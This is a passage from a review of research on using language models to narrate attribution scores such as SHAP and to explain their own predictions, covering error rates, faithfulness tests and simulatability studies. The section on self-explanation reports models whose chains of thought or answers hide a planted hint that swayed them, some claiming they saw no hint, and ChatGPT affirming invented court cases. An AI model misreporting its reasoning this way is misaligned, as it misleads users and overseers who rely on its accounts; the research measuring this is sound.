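*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) deals with this problem by using one instance of GPT-4o to write each text and another to grade it. The writer receives the most influential features as a list of triples, which for the loan would be (missed payments, yes, 0.25) and (time in current job, short, 0.10). It also receives a line explaining what the triples contain and another stating what the model predicts. The user can add a few sample texts in the style they want. In an example about house prices, where a living area of 2,090 square feet had a SHAP value of 16,382, GPT-4o wrote that this space "increases the predicted house price by about $16,400".

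The grader compares the finished text with the triples and the samples:

- *Accuracy* is 1 if all the values and directions in the text match the scores, and 0 otherwise. Leaving a feature out does not count as an error.
- *Completeness* is 2 if the text gives every feature with its value and direction, 1 if it mentions every feature but omits some of these details, and 0 if it omits a feature.
- *Fluency* runs from 0 to 4 and measures how closely the style matches the sample texts.
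- *Conciseness* also runs from 0 to 4 and depends only on the number of words. A text within the limit gets 4, a text at least twice as long gets 0, and the grade falls steadily in between.

Zytek and colleagues rescaled the grades so that each counted for up to 4 points. They also had GPT-4o generate extra sample texts and kept only those with top or near-top grades. The table shows the average grades for three of the settings they tried.

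| Sample texts | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.3 |
| Five handwritten | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.7 |
| One handwritten, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.0 |

Without samples, GPT-4o reported the scores perfectly but at length and in its own style. Samples improved the style but made the rationales somewhat less correct. The mixed samples seem to achieve both good style and correctness, but this result is uncertain because the accuracy grades average about 3.2, not 3.8, in the breakdown by dataset for the two best settings.

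The grades also depend on how accurate the grader is. It agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 texts for accuracy and on 96% of another 50 for completeness. But Zytek and colleagues had adjusted its instructions until it agreed with those same labels, so it probably does worse on new material. In the two best settings, it gave a failing grade to every text in one set about malware in PDF files. The writer had imitated phrases from the sample texts such as "the larger file size", which the grader couldn't check because it had no information about how large such files usually are. So the samples may have reduced accuracy less than the grades suggest.

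In a more worrying mistake, the grader marked an accurate text as inaccurate. The text said that a model had counted a mushroom's lack of odour and broad gills as signs that it was poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training had made GPT-4o cautious about mushrooms. GPT-4o may also have compared the text with general knowledge instead of the scores, since one of the handwritten samples treats a lack of odour as a sign that a mushroom is safe. A grader that does this will tend to reject accurate texts about strange patterns, which are the ones readers most need to know about.

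When Zytek and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a much smaller language model, write the rationales, it scored 3.91 for fluency but only 0.98 for accuracy. Readers therefore can't assume that a fluent rationale is accurate.

Explingo mostly leaves out the reasons behind the patterns it describes. Zytek and colleagues mention, as future work, text that would explain why a house built in 1930 should cost more, for instance because older houses have better materials. Their accuracy grade could not check such a reason, because the attribution scores contain nothing to compare it with.

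### Supplying the context

Feature names and numbers alone may not give a language model enough information to interpret the names. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a bank's system for finding accounts that criminals use to move stolen money. Its language model described the feature "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" as "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". Analysts reported that such summaries helped them decide sooner whether an alert deserved a closer look.

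*ContextualSHAP* is a software package that lets the developer supply readable names for the features, a description of each, background on the model's purpose, the language to write in, and whether the reader is a layperson or an expert. The package sends this information to GPT-4o with the SHAP values and the chart. It adds a standing instruction that the result is a statistical prediction, not a diagnosis. The instruction also defines the chart's symbols, because ChatGPT had confused the base value with the prediction in early trials.

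In the package's main example, a model predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. For one patient, GPT-4o correctly reported that a high level of the enzyme GGT had raised the prediction, but added that the level might be "due to alcohol use". The model had no data on drinking. A doctor might find the suggestion useful, but a patient could easily mistake it for something the model had detected.

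Five laypeople and two doctors rated how well they felt they understood each of three versions of the explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | SHAP chart alone | Chart with simple ChatGPT text | Chart with ContextualSHAP text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

Most of the laypeople's improvement came from having any text at all, and their best score was only slightly above the middle of the scale. The doctors could already read the chart and wanted shorter texts. Seven people's ratings of their own understanding are weak evidence, but the difference between the groups is what one would expect.

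Giving a language model typical values helps it use comparative words like "larger". In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had language models explain refusals to loan applicants, among others. Their prompt describes the data, explains what SHAP values mean, lists the applicant's details beside the averages for accepted applicants, gives the top three SHAP values, and sets out the writing task. With those averages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could tell one applicant that a 48-month loan was "dramatically longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants".

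An applicant might well want this comparison. However, SHAP values normally start from the average prediction over everyone, so the reasons in the text may be selected using one comparison while the figures come from another.

Van den Bulck and colleagues also measured how often each language model correctly reported whether a feature had counted for or against the person. GPT-4o mini was right 71% of the time, GPT-4.1 94% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly 99%. In most of the errors, across all the models, a feature that had helped the person was given as a reason for the refusal. Stronger models evidently make few errors in copying the scores, at least when there are only three.

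### Checking the text item by item

Rationales that are longer or written by weaker language models are still worth checking against the scores. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) replaces Explingo's overall accuracy grade with a check of each item. A language model reads the text and extracts each feature's importance rank, direction of effect and value. An ordinary program compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches, and the model that wrote the text then revises it.

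The experiment started with 100 texts from an older DeepSeek model, the worst of four batches, to leave room for improvement. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked and rewrote them, the number with errors fell from 30 to 3. When another component spelled out how to correct each error, 9 texts still had errors. When yet another suggested smoother transitions, the order of the features became less accurate on four of the five datasets. As with Explingo's sample texts, improving the style made the texts somewhat less correct.

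The check covers only what is in the SHAP table. It would catch a text that called the short job the main reason for the loan prediction, but not the remark about unstable income. It also depends on the SHAP values describing the model correctly.

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) criticises existing systems for doing too little to separate four jobs: choosing the evidence, framing it for the reader, putting it into words, and checking the result. For the free-written loan text, for example, one request covered every job except checking, so nobody could tell whether "income may not yet be stable" was meant as evidence or was only there to finish the sentence.

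### Letting the predicting model explain itself

All systems that narrate an attribution need one model to predict and another program to write. A conventional credit model, for example, outputs only a number, so a separate program has to put the explanation into words. A language model can give both the estimate and the reason for it in a single reply, because its output is text.

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used small language models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to assess loans from LendingClub. The prompt listed 21 features of a loan, including the borrower's income and length of employment, and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay in full, followed by a brief explanation.

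A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. If the estimate comes first, the explanation can't have influenced it. When the model writes "because of the missed payments", it has already written 55%, and it is producing words that fit both the application and that number. If someone had changed the number to 10% before the model continued, it would probably have given reasons for that too.

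In a chain of thought, the reasons come first:

> The applicant has missed payments before, which is a warning sign. They also started their job recently, so they are more likely to lose their income. Together these point to a high risk, estimated at 55%.

When a model writes its reasons before its estimate, it bases the estimate on both the application and those reasons, so the reasons can influence the result. But the model might have given the same estimate from the application alone. Researchers originally adopted this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, to improve answers rather than to explain them. Some newer language models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write a chain of thought without being prompted to.

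Neither arrangement requires an attribution, but SHAP also works on language models, so researchers can compute one as a check. AlMarri and colleagues added the 21 features in four random orders. Each order required 22 estimates, one before any feature was added and one after each addition, and each estimate was averaged over five background applicants. Explaining a single loan therefore took 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 requests. They found that the models' own explanations often did not match the SHAP values.

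In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether each feature's effect was positive, negative or neutral in three financial tasks, including loan repayment. They then compared the answers with the direction of the features' SHAP values. When the models also had to give a brief reason, their answers matched for between 29% and 57% of features on average, compared with 33% for guessing.

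The test is harsh because each question named a feature but described no applicant. The answers therefore show how a model describes the feature in general, which may differ from how it would explain a particular loan decision. The models also predicted poorly. Still, AlMarri and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, which is that the models answered from the feature's name, since a word like "profit" sounds positive however the model uses the feature. The writer of a narrated attribution can copy from a table of scores, but a model that explains its own prediction normally has nothing comparable in its input.

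### What quality ratings measure

In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested how much the table of attribution scores adds to a text by producing some texts without it. They generated 660 texts explaining forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The texts differed in the forecasting model, the attribution (SHAP, LIME or none), the language model that wrote them, and the style of prompt. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then rated each text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to laypeople, relevance to experts, and helpfulness. The table shows the averages over all four criteria.

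| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 4.66 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 4.29 |
| Written by Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 3.90 |
| With SHAP values | 4.28 |
| With LIME scores | 4.28 |
| With no attribution | 4.24 |

The choice of language model accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the criterion. The attribution made a reliable difference only to relevance for experts, where it accounted for 2% of the variation; texts with SHAP values scored 3.97 and texts without any attribution scored 3.78. Elaborate prompts did little to improve the ratings. Merging several drafts raised the average from 4.35 to 4.44 at about seven times the cost, and telling the model to reason step by step lowered the average.

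A writer without an attribution has no information about how the forecasting model used its features. It has the forecast, the recent consumption, the time of year and the model's usual error, and it can add that people use more electricity in winter. It uses these to justify the forecast, and the judges rated the resulting text almost as highly as one written with attribution scores. Even the accuracy ratings were close, at 4.49 without an attribution and 4.53 with SHAP. Accuracy was supposed to measure faithfulness to the scores, but when there were none, the judges could only check the other facts.

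A rating above 4 shows that a text is well written and agrees with what the writer was told, but not that a reader would learn anything about the model from it. To test that, researchers need to compare the text with one written without the attribution scores. Neither the Explingo nor the ContextualSHAP evaluation included this comparison. In later experiments, Lukassen and colleagues found that texts of this quality did not make language-model judges more accurate at any of five tasks.

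The study has clear weaknesses. The 660 texts explain forecasts for only three weeks, and no people rated them. The judges came from the same model families as two of the three writers. The third writer, Llama, got the lowest ratings, though it was also by far the smallest. Household electricity use is also easy to guess about. The attribution scores might matter more for a model that had learned something surprising, such as that "problems" was a good sign in the reviews, because a writer without the scores would almost certainly guess wrong.

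## Where a rationale departs from what the model did

A rationale can be well written and still give a false account of the model. For the applicant with missed payments and a new job, each of these sentences would do so:

| Fault | Example sentence | What the loan model does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or direction | "The short time in the current job lowered the risk by 10 percentage points." | The short job raises the prediction. |
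| Omitted factor | "The risk is 55% because the applicant has missed payments." | Applicants with missed payments and a long-held job get 25%. |
| Added causal story | "Missed payments raise the risk because they show that money is tight." | The model has learned that missed payments go with default, but has no information about why. |
| Reason the model never used | "A recent house move also counted against the applicant." | The model ignores house moves. |

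A program can catch the wrong direction and the house move by comparing the text with the SHAP values. Omissions are harder to judge, because every short explanation leaves something out. The omission here misleads because it implies that anyone with missed payments gets about 55%. The causal story is the hardest to deal with, because no score can confirm or refute it. Even if money really is tight for this applicant, the sentence would still be false as a report of what the model did.

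### How often narrated attributions are wrong

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured error rates on real loan data, a set of German applications from the 1970s. Five language models each explained 100 refusals, working from the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows how often the texts correctly stated a feature's value (such as a 48-month loan), the direction of its effect, and its rank in importance.

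| | Value | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Many of the direction errors occurred where the credit model had learned something that sounds wrong. It counted having no checking account, no known savings, or a credit history labelled "critical" in the applicant's favour. These three facts accounted for 43% of the direction errors on loans. GPT-4o mini described them wrongly every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 got them right in 80% to 94% of cases.

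Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors "plausible falsehoods". They are worse than random errors because a reader has no reason to doubt a sentence that agrees with common sense. An applicant who read that the lack of a checking account had counted against him might open one, which could make the model's next prediction less favorable to him.

The errors can also affect some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always made the prediction more favorable, but GPT-4o mini reversed this effect in 37 of 39 texts. More women than men had experience in that range. As a result, GPT-4o mini correctly stated the direction of the most important feature's effect for 70% of the men but only 37% of the women. Hiding the employees' sex from the model does not solve this, because the error depends on years of experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and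 GPT-4.1 showed no such gaps in accuracy.

Even the weakest language model mentioned 94% of the features listed in its prompt, but the prompt listed only three of the 17 features that the credit model used. So whoever wrote the prompt had chosen to leave out most of the information that applicants didn't receive.

Some texts also gave reasons that the predicting model had never used. For data on Portuguese students, the prompt stated that the model had not used the students' health. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health for 28% of the students whose health was fair or worse, and nearly half of its remarks about health presented it as affecting the outcome. In a third of the student cases, all three listed features favoured the student, so the prompt gave no obvious reason for the bad prediction. In those cases, two of the language models sometimes made up a reason, referring to past "challenges"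 in texts for students who had never failed a class.

He and Martens found the same problem with different language models. In one case, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but according to the text, it had lowered that chance.

Both studies used a language model to extract the claims from each text before comparing them with the scores, so their counts depend on how well the extraction works. *How good is my story?* (2024) tested this step by shuffling the SHAP values among the features before the writing model received them. The checker flagged all the resulting texts, and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct texts. The counts for direction and order therefore look reliable.

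Nobody has a comparable count of the causal stories that rationales add. He and Martens tried to measure at least a text's plausibility, based on how predictable its wording was to a language model, but dropped the measure because scores hardly differed between first drafts and corrected versions.

The best evidence that language models add their own reasons to rationales comes from reading the texts. In *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025) had ChatGPT, Claude and Llama describe in prose the LIME and SHAP scores for a program that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Across 480 trials, the language models repeatedly added their own reasons for a word's score or questioned whether the word should have counted at all. An instruction to give no personal reasons only partly prevented this.

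When the program misclassified a review, Claude sometimes explained the correct prediction instead of the one the program had made. After Lungu and Trăușan-Matu told it what the program had predicted, Claude changed the sentence that stated the prediction but left the reasons alone. For a loan, this would produce a letter that announced a refusal and then listed grounds for approval. They give no error rates, and their standard prompts didn't state the prediction, whereas any sensible loan system would include it.

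Conversation adds another difficulty, because the system has to answer whatever the user asks. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, took questions people had asked about loan and diabetes predictions and compared the original template answers with new ones from OpenAI's GPT (they name both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o). Nine experts and eleven laypeople rated the answers' factual correctness from 1 to 5.

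| | Template | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, answers about SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| Experts, all answers | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Laypeople, answers about SHAP values | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Laypeople, all answers | 3.59 | 3.79 |

The differences among laypeople could be due to chance, but the experts rated the SHAP answers low because some of them misdescribed the chart. To help ordinary users, the designers had flipped the chart so that positive bars always pointed towards the good outcome. The prompt explained this, but GPT sometimes followed the usual convention instead and wrote, for example, that blue bars were negative.

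The score of 2.35 rests on only five answers and is not an error rate, and the experts hardly agreed about correctness. Still, the result suggests that a developer who changes what a plus sign means should check the narration again or keep the template.

### Faults in the attribution itself

A narration that passes every check can still be false of the model, because the checks only compare it with the attribution. The house move in the invented bank is an example. The version of SHAP that respects correlations gives it a score of 0.04, so a narration might include this sentence:

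> The recent house move raised the estimate by 4 percentage points.

The sentence matches the score in feature, direction and number, but the model ignores house moves.

A checker can also reject a true sentence. For example, it may be true that the estimate would be 30 percentage points lower if the applicant had held the job for longer, but a checker that has only the SHAP value of 0.10 would count the 30 as an error. To include such sentences safely, a developer has to run the model on altered applications and check the text against those results too.

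### Testing a language model's account of itself

A self-generated rationale usually comes with no table of scores, so researchers change the input and see what happens. For a loan, the test would go like this:

1. Give the language model the application and record its answer, say "refuse".
2. Add a line such as "The branch manager expects this applicant to repay", and ask again.
3. If the answer changes to "approve", conclude that the added line influenced it.
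4. Look for the line in the new explanation. If the explanation mentions only the applicant's income and job, it is unfaithful, because it leaves out what changed the answer.

Cases where the answer stays the same don't count, since the line may have had no influence to report. The result is therefore a proportion:

faithfulness rate = (answers that changed and whose explanation mentions the added line) ÷ (answers that changed)

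*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that an added line that influences one model may have no effect on another, so researchers have to find influential additions for each model separately.

The best-known early use of this test is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted significantly, but their chains of thought did not mention the suggestion. Later researchers studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before each answer, and found that some wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but used the hint anyway.

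Newer models do better, though results vary a lot. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on questions with planted hints. The largest count, in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), covers 12 open reasoning models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. It distinguishes the "thinking" text, which users often don't see, from the answer they receive.

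| Where the text mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Thinking and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The thinking text mentioned the hint in almost nine in ten cases, but the answer did in only one in three. A researcher who reads both would find these models fairly open about the hints, but a rejected applicant would probably see only the answer. *Lie to Me* found a similar gap using a rough keyword count. Only two of its models were fairly consistent between thinking text and answer. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in 99.3% of its thinking texts and 79.9% of its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 in 95.5% and 72.5%.

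*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on naturally worded questions with no planted hints. This matters because planted hints are artificial, and a bank could keep them out of its prompts. Some models were systematically biased towards certain answers and wrote reasons that never mentioned the bias. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but they too were sometimes unfaithful.

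Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, came closer to the loan case by testing ordinary features. Their language models chose between two options, such as two drugs, that were each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The models then named the attribute that had mattered most. To work out which one really had, Freedman and Toni fitted a simple formula to thousands of each model's choices:

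log-odds of choosing option A = β₀ + Σ βᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the difference between the options on attribute i, and βᵢ is the weight that best fits the model's past choices. The inferred main reason is the attribute with the largest product βᵢdᵢ in favour of the predicted choice. The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices correctly, so the choices were far from random.

The attribute the language model named matched the inferred one 61.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from naming attributes at random. The highest match rate was 85.2%, for GPT-5-mini on public policy questions when it reasoned first, and the lowest was 36.8%, for GPT-5-nano on software questions when it did not reason first. Reasoning first raised the match rate on all three topics for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B. The reasoning version of Ministral-3-14B had a lower match rate than the ordinary version on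 all three.

The named and inferred reasons differed in 42% of cases when two attributes mattered almost equally, against 11% when one was clearly ahead. The formula could also be wrong, because it assumes that the effects of attributes add up, which is untrue even of the invented loan model. Freedman and Toni therefore took 314 cases where the named and inferred reasons differed and removed each attribute in turn. Removing the inferred reason changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. When the two reasons conflict, the inferred one is usually the better guide to what the language model did.

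None of these experiments used the most capable models of late 2026. Newer and larger models have tended to give more faithful explanations, but we can only guess how faithful the explanations of today's best models are.

The test also has weaknesses. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model can give different answers to the same input, and that removing a comma may be enough to change an answer. Some of the apparent influence of the branch manager's line could therefore be noise. Researchers can reduce this problem by running both versions many times and comparing how often each answer occurs. An altered input may also look unnatural and cause behaviour that would not otherwise occur, which is harder to address.

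Passing the test also doesn't show that the whole explanation is accurate. An explanation that mentions the branch manager's opinion has reported one influence correctly, but what it says about the applicant's income may still be wrong.

### Whether the cited features matter

A language model could give a poor account of how it reached its answer and still cite the facts that matter for the outcome. Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) tested this on grocery shopping in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 28 features of a customer's history with a product, such as how often the customer bought it and how long ago. The models estimated how likely the customer was to buy it again, cited exactly three features, and wrote an explanation.

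Cao and colleagues also trained two conventional models on the same features and computed attributions for each. For the tree-based model they used TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for such models. For the neural network they used integrated gradients, which moves the input from a baseline to its actual values and adds up each feature's effect on the output at each step.

They then replaced the three chosen features with typical values and measured how much worse the conventional model ranked the products. A larger fall in ranking quality means the features mattered more. The table shows the fall in the tree-based model's ranking score, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the top five products.

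| Who chose the three features | Instacart | Dunnhumby | Private retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.039 | 0.084 | 0.126 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.036 | 0.112 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.012 | −0.015 | 0.074 |
| GPT-4o | 0.046 | −0.032 | 0.059 |
| GPT-4o, revised prompt | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.102 |

TreeSHAP has an unfair advantage here because it has access to the model under test. Integrated gradients is a better comparison because its scores came from a different model. It still found important features in all three datasets, while the language models did so in two. In the third, Dunnhumby, the features they cited were about as useful as randomly chosen ones. The revised prompt, which added how each value ranked against others, helped a lot with the private retailer's data but not reliably elsewhere. With only 100 customers per dataset,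 small differences mean little.

This tests whether the cited features mattered to other models that predicted the same purchases. Cao and colleagues note that it does not test whether the citations are faithful to the language model's own reasoning. For the loan officer, the equivalent test would be whether the cited facts help to predict default, which she may well care about more than faithfulness.

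They also compared 3,599 of the Instacart explanations with the features cited for them. The numbers in the text were consistent with the data 99.6% of the time, and 95.1% of the types of reason in the text came from the cited features, but the text omitted about a quarter of the cited types. The language models were evidently much better at putting evidence into words than at choosing it, which is a good argument for having an attribution method choose the features and a language model write the sentences.

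### Are self-generated rationales explanations at all?

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that these texts have a more basic problem than their error rate. When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and produces more text. A real explanation would refer to what produced the answer, such as the training data or the values computed inside the network. If the model cannot access this information when it writes, the text cannot reflect it, "accurately or otherwise". In Sarkar's view, asking for the answer and the explanation together makes no difference.

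Sarkar calls a model's rationales for its own output "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. In one example, New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had invented were real. ChatGPT replied that they were and that legal databases contained them, and the lawyers filed a brief that included the cases.

The argument does not apply to narrated attributions, since Sarkar counts SHAP and LIME as genuine explanations.

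The argument against self-generated rationales is strong but goes too far. In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasons before its estimate, so they can influence it. Even when the reasons come afterwards, a typical language model reuses internal values that it computed while reading the application, so it may have some information about how the estimate arose. Experiments have to determine whether it uses that information. Results so far, such as the 61% match in Freedman and Toni's study, show more agreement than pure invention would produce, but not enough to make the rationales reliable self-reports.

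Sarkar could fairly answer that a model can give the correct reason for a prediction without any access to the process that produced it. Almost anyone would guess that missed payments counted against a loan applicant, and a language model could make the same guess when explaining its own prediction.

The usual reply is that a reason can be useful without describing the computation, and Sarkar accepts much of this. People rarely explain their own behaviour by describing their neurons. Someone who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and gains little from knowing how the system wrote it. Sarkar proposes that the system give a disclaimer that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

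Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that language models lack access to their own workings. They suggest treating self-generated rationales as arguments for a person to evaluate. A hospital system, for example, could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. But they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to conflict with this suggestion, because if the doctor can check the evidence, it shouldn't matter whether the model relied on it.

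Which side is right depends on what the reader wants to do. Suppose a bank's language model justifies a high estimate of default risk by writing that new employees are more likely to be laid off. A loan officer deciding for herself can look into this by asking about the applicant's employer and contract. The remark is useful to her if it is true of borrowers, even if it played no part in the estimate.

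Suppose she learns that the new job is a promotion within the same company. Before she adjusts the estimate, she needs to know whether the short time in the job raised it, and by how much. Sarkar is right in this case, and a good argument about layoffs could lead her to correct for something that never affected the model's estimate. An applicant who wants to challenge the refusal needs the same information, as do a regulator looking for discrimination and the bank itself, if the law requires it to state the reasons its system actually used. To give any of them a reliable answer, the bank would have to run the language model on altered applications and report what changed.

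## Whether a rationale lets a reader predict the model

A loan officer who understands how missed payments and short jobs affect the model's predictions should be able to roughly predict its output for the next applicant. Researchers use this idea to test explanations. A reader predicts the model's output on a new input, first without the explanation and then with it, and the explanation's score is the improvement in accuracy. The readers are sometimes people, but many recent experiments use language models instead.

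### The simulation test

For the invented loan model, the test could go like this:

1. Show the officer the application with missed payments and a short job, and the prediction of 55%.
2. Describe another applicant, who has also missed payments but has held the same job for ten years, and ask what the model will predict.
3. Show her the explanation of the 55%, and ask again.
4. Run the model on the other applicant and mark both answers.

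After many such cases, the score is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) traces this design to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed it in 2017, and to Hase and Bansal.

A reader's prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which covers explanations for a bird-recognition model, scores guesses this way, so someone who knows birds well can do badly by naming the right bird when the model has named the wrong one.

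The subtraction is necessary because readers can often predict the model's output without an explanation. If the officer already gets 80% of cases right, she has learned little from an explanation that raises her accuracy to 82%.

Most checks for faithfulness suit one kind of explanation. A program can compare a narrated attribution with the table of scores it describes, but a self-generated rationale has no such table. Hong and Roth argue that the different kinds can be compared by simulatability, or how well a reader can predict the model's output. Readers can see a chart, a template sentence or a chain of thought before answering the same question, and the gain from each can be measured in percentage points of accuracy.

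However, the result depends heavily on the questions. The loan officer's rationale included the figure of 25% for an applicant with more time in the job, so she could pass step 3 by copying it. That figure is useful to her, but copying it doesn't show how well she would predict the model's output for applicants the rationale doesn't mention. Better predictions also don't prove that the rationale is faithful. If it taught her something true about borrowers that the model had also learned, her predictions would improve even if it misdescribed how the model works.

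### What people could predict

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, compared four kinds of explanation for the predictions of BERT, an early language model. BERT had sorted 80 film reviews into positive and negative, and 120 news articles into four topics. For three of the explanations, integrated gradients gave each word a score:

- A heat map coloured the words by score.
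- A template named the highest-scoring words and phrases.
- GPT-3.5 wrote a short text from the scores and the predicted label. Feldhus and colleagues then removed the label and its close synonyms.

The fourth kind, highlighted words, came from a separate system that picks out important parts of a text. It covered only the reviews. Ten people with degrees in computational linguistics but little or no experience with explanation methods saw each text with one explanation and guessed BERT's label. The table shows how often they were right.

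| | Heat map | Highlighted words | Template | GPT-3.5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.8% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Film reviews BERT got wrong | 74.5% | 58.4% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| News articles | 79.8% | – | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News articles BERT got wrong | 70.2% | – | 69.4% | 64.5% |

The GPT-3.5 text helped participants most on film reviews and least on news, but they rated it the most helpful format for both. On news, they rated it 5.63 out of 7 and the heat maps 5.26, although the heat maps had helped them more.

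One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-3.5's rationales sometimes included doubts about BERT's wrong predictions, especially on film reviews. With two labels, a reader who sees such doubts can work out the prediction by picking the less obvious label, but with four topics, three candidates remain. Removing the label can also leave other clues to it. For example, a reader can tell that BERT's label was "positive" from a text about how much the reviewer enjoyed the film.

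The experiment had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show that explanations improved participants' guesses. Feldhus and colleagues chose the cases so that BERT was wrong on 25% of the reviews and 47% of the articles. Someone who ignored the explanations and always named the true label would therefore have scored 75% on the reviews and 53% on the articles, which gives a rough baseline. Participants beat it with every explanation format, so the explanations did convey something about BERT's choice. But participants were guessing the prediction being explained, which is easier than predicting a new case.

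*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with 28 people that included both the missing baseline and new cases. It used yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of the first answer.

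Participants' accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more right answers in 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With so few participants, a two-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, the explanations mainly made people more confident that they could predict the model.

The gain depended on the kind of follow-up question. It was 6 points when the follow-up added a relevant fact to the original question, and between −2 and 1 when a language model had written the follow-up freely. Participants' notes show why some explanations helped. One participant had read that a school-lunch programme serves eligible students, and applied that criterion to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation, which compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs,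 led a participant to abandon a correct guess and predict that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models. The explanations helped the weaker model by about 30 points and the stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for people. This may be partly because the language models could decline to guess, and an explanation may have made them more willing to answer. On the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A large gain for a language model is therefore poor evidence that people would gain.

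### What a language model could predict

Experiments that use language models as readers can still compare many kinds of explanation under the same conditions, which would otherwise require a great many human participants. The most complete comparison of narrated attributions and self-generated rationales is *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by Hong and Roth. Three small language models, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each answered 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage, and some couldn't be answered from it. The reader, GPT-5-mini, saw the first question, the small model's answer and the second question, then predicted the small model's second answer.

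For the narrated attributions, Hong and Roth used a form of SHAP that alters parts of the passage and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. A template then named the top-scoring sentence, the top-scoring word or both. GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence. The self-generated rationales were either chains of thought or reasons the model gave after its answer. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

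| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Template with top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with top sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reason given after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Template with top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

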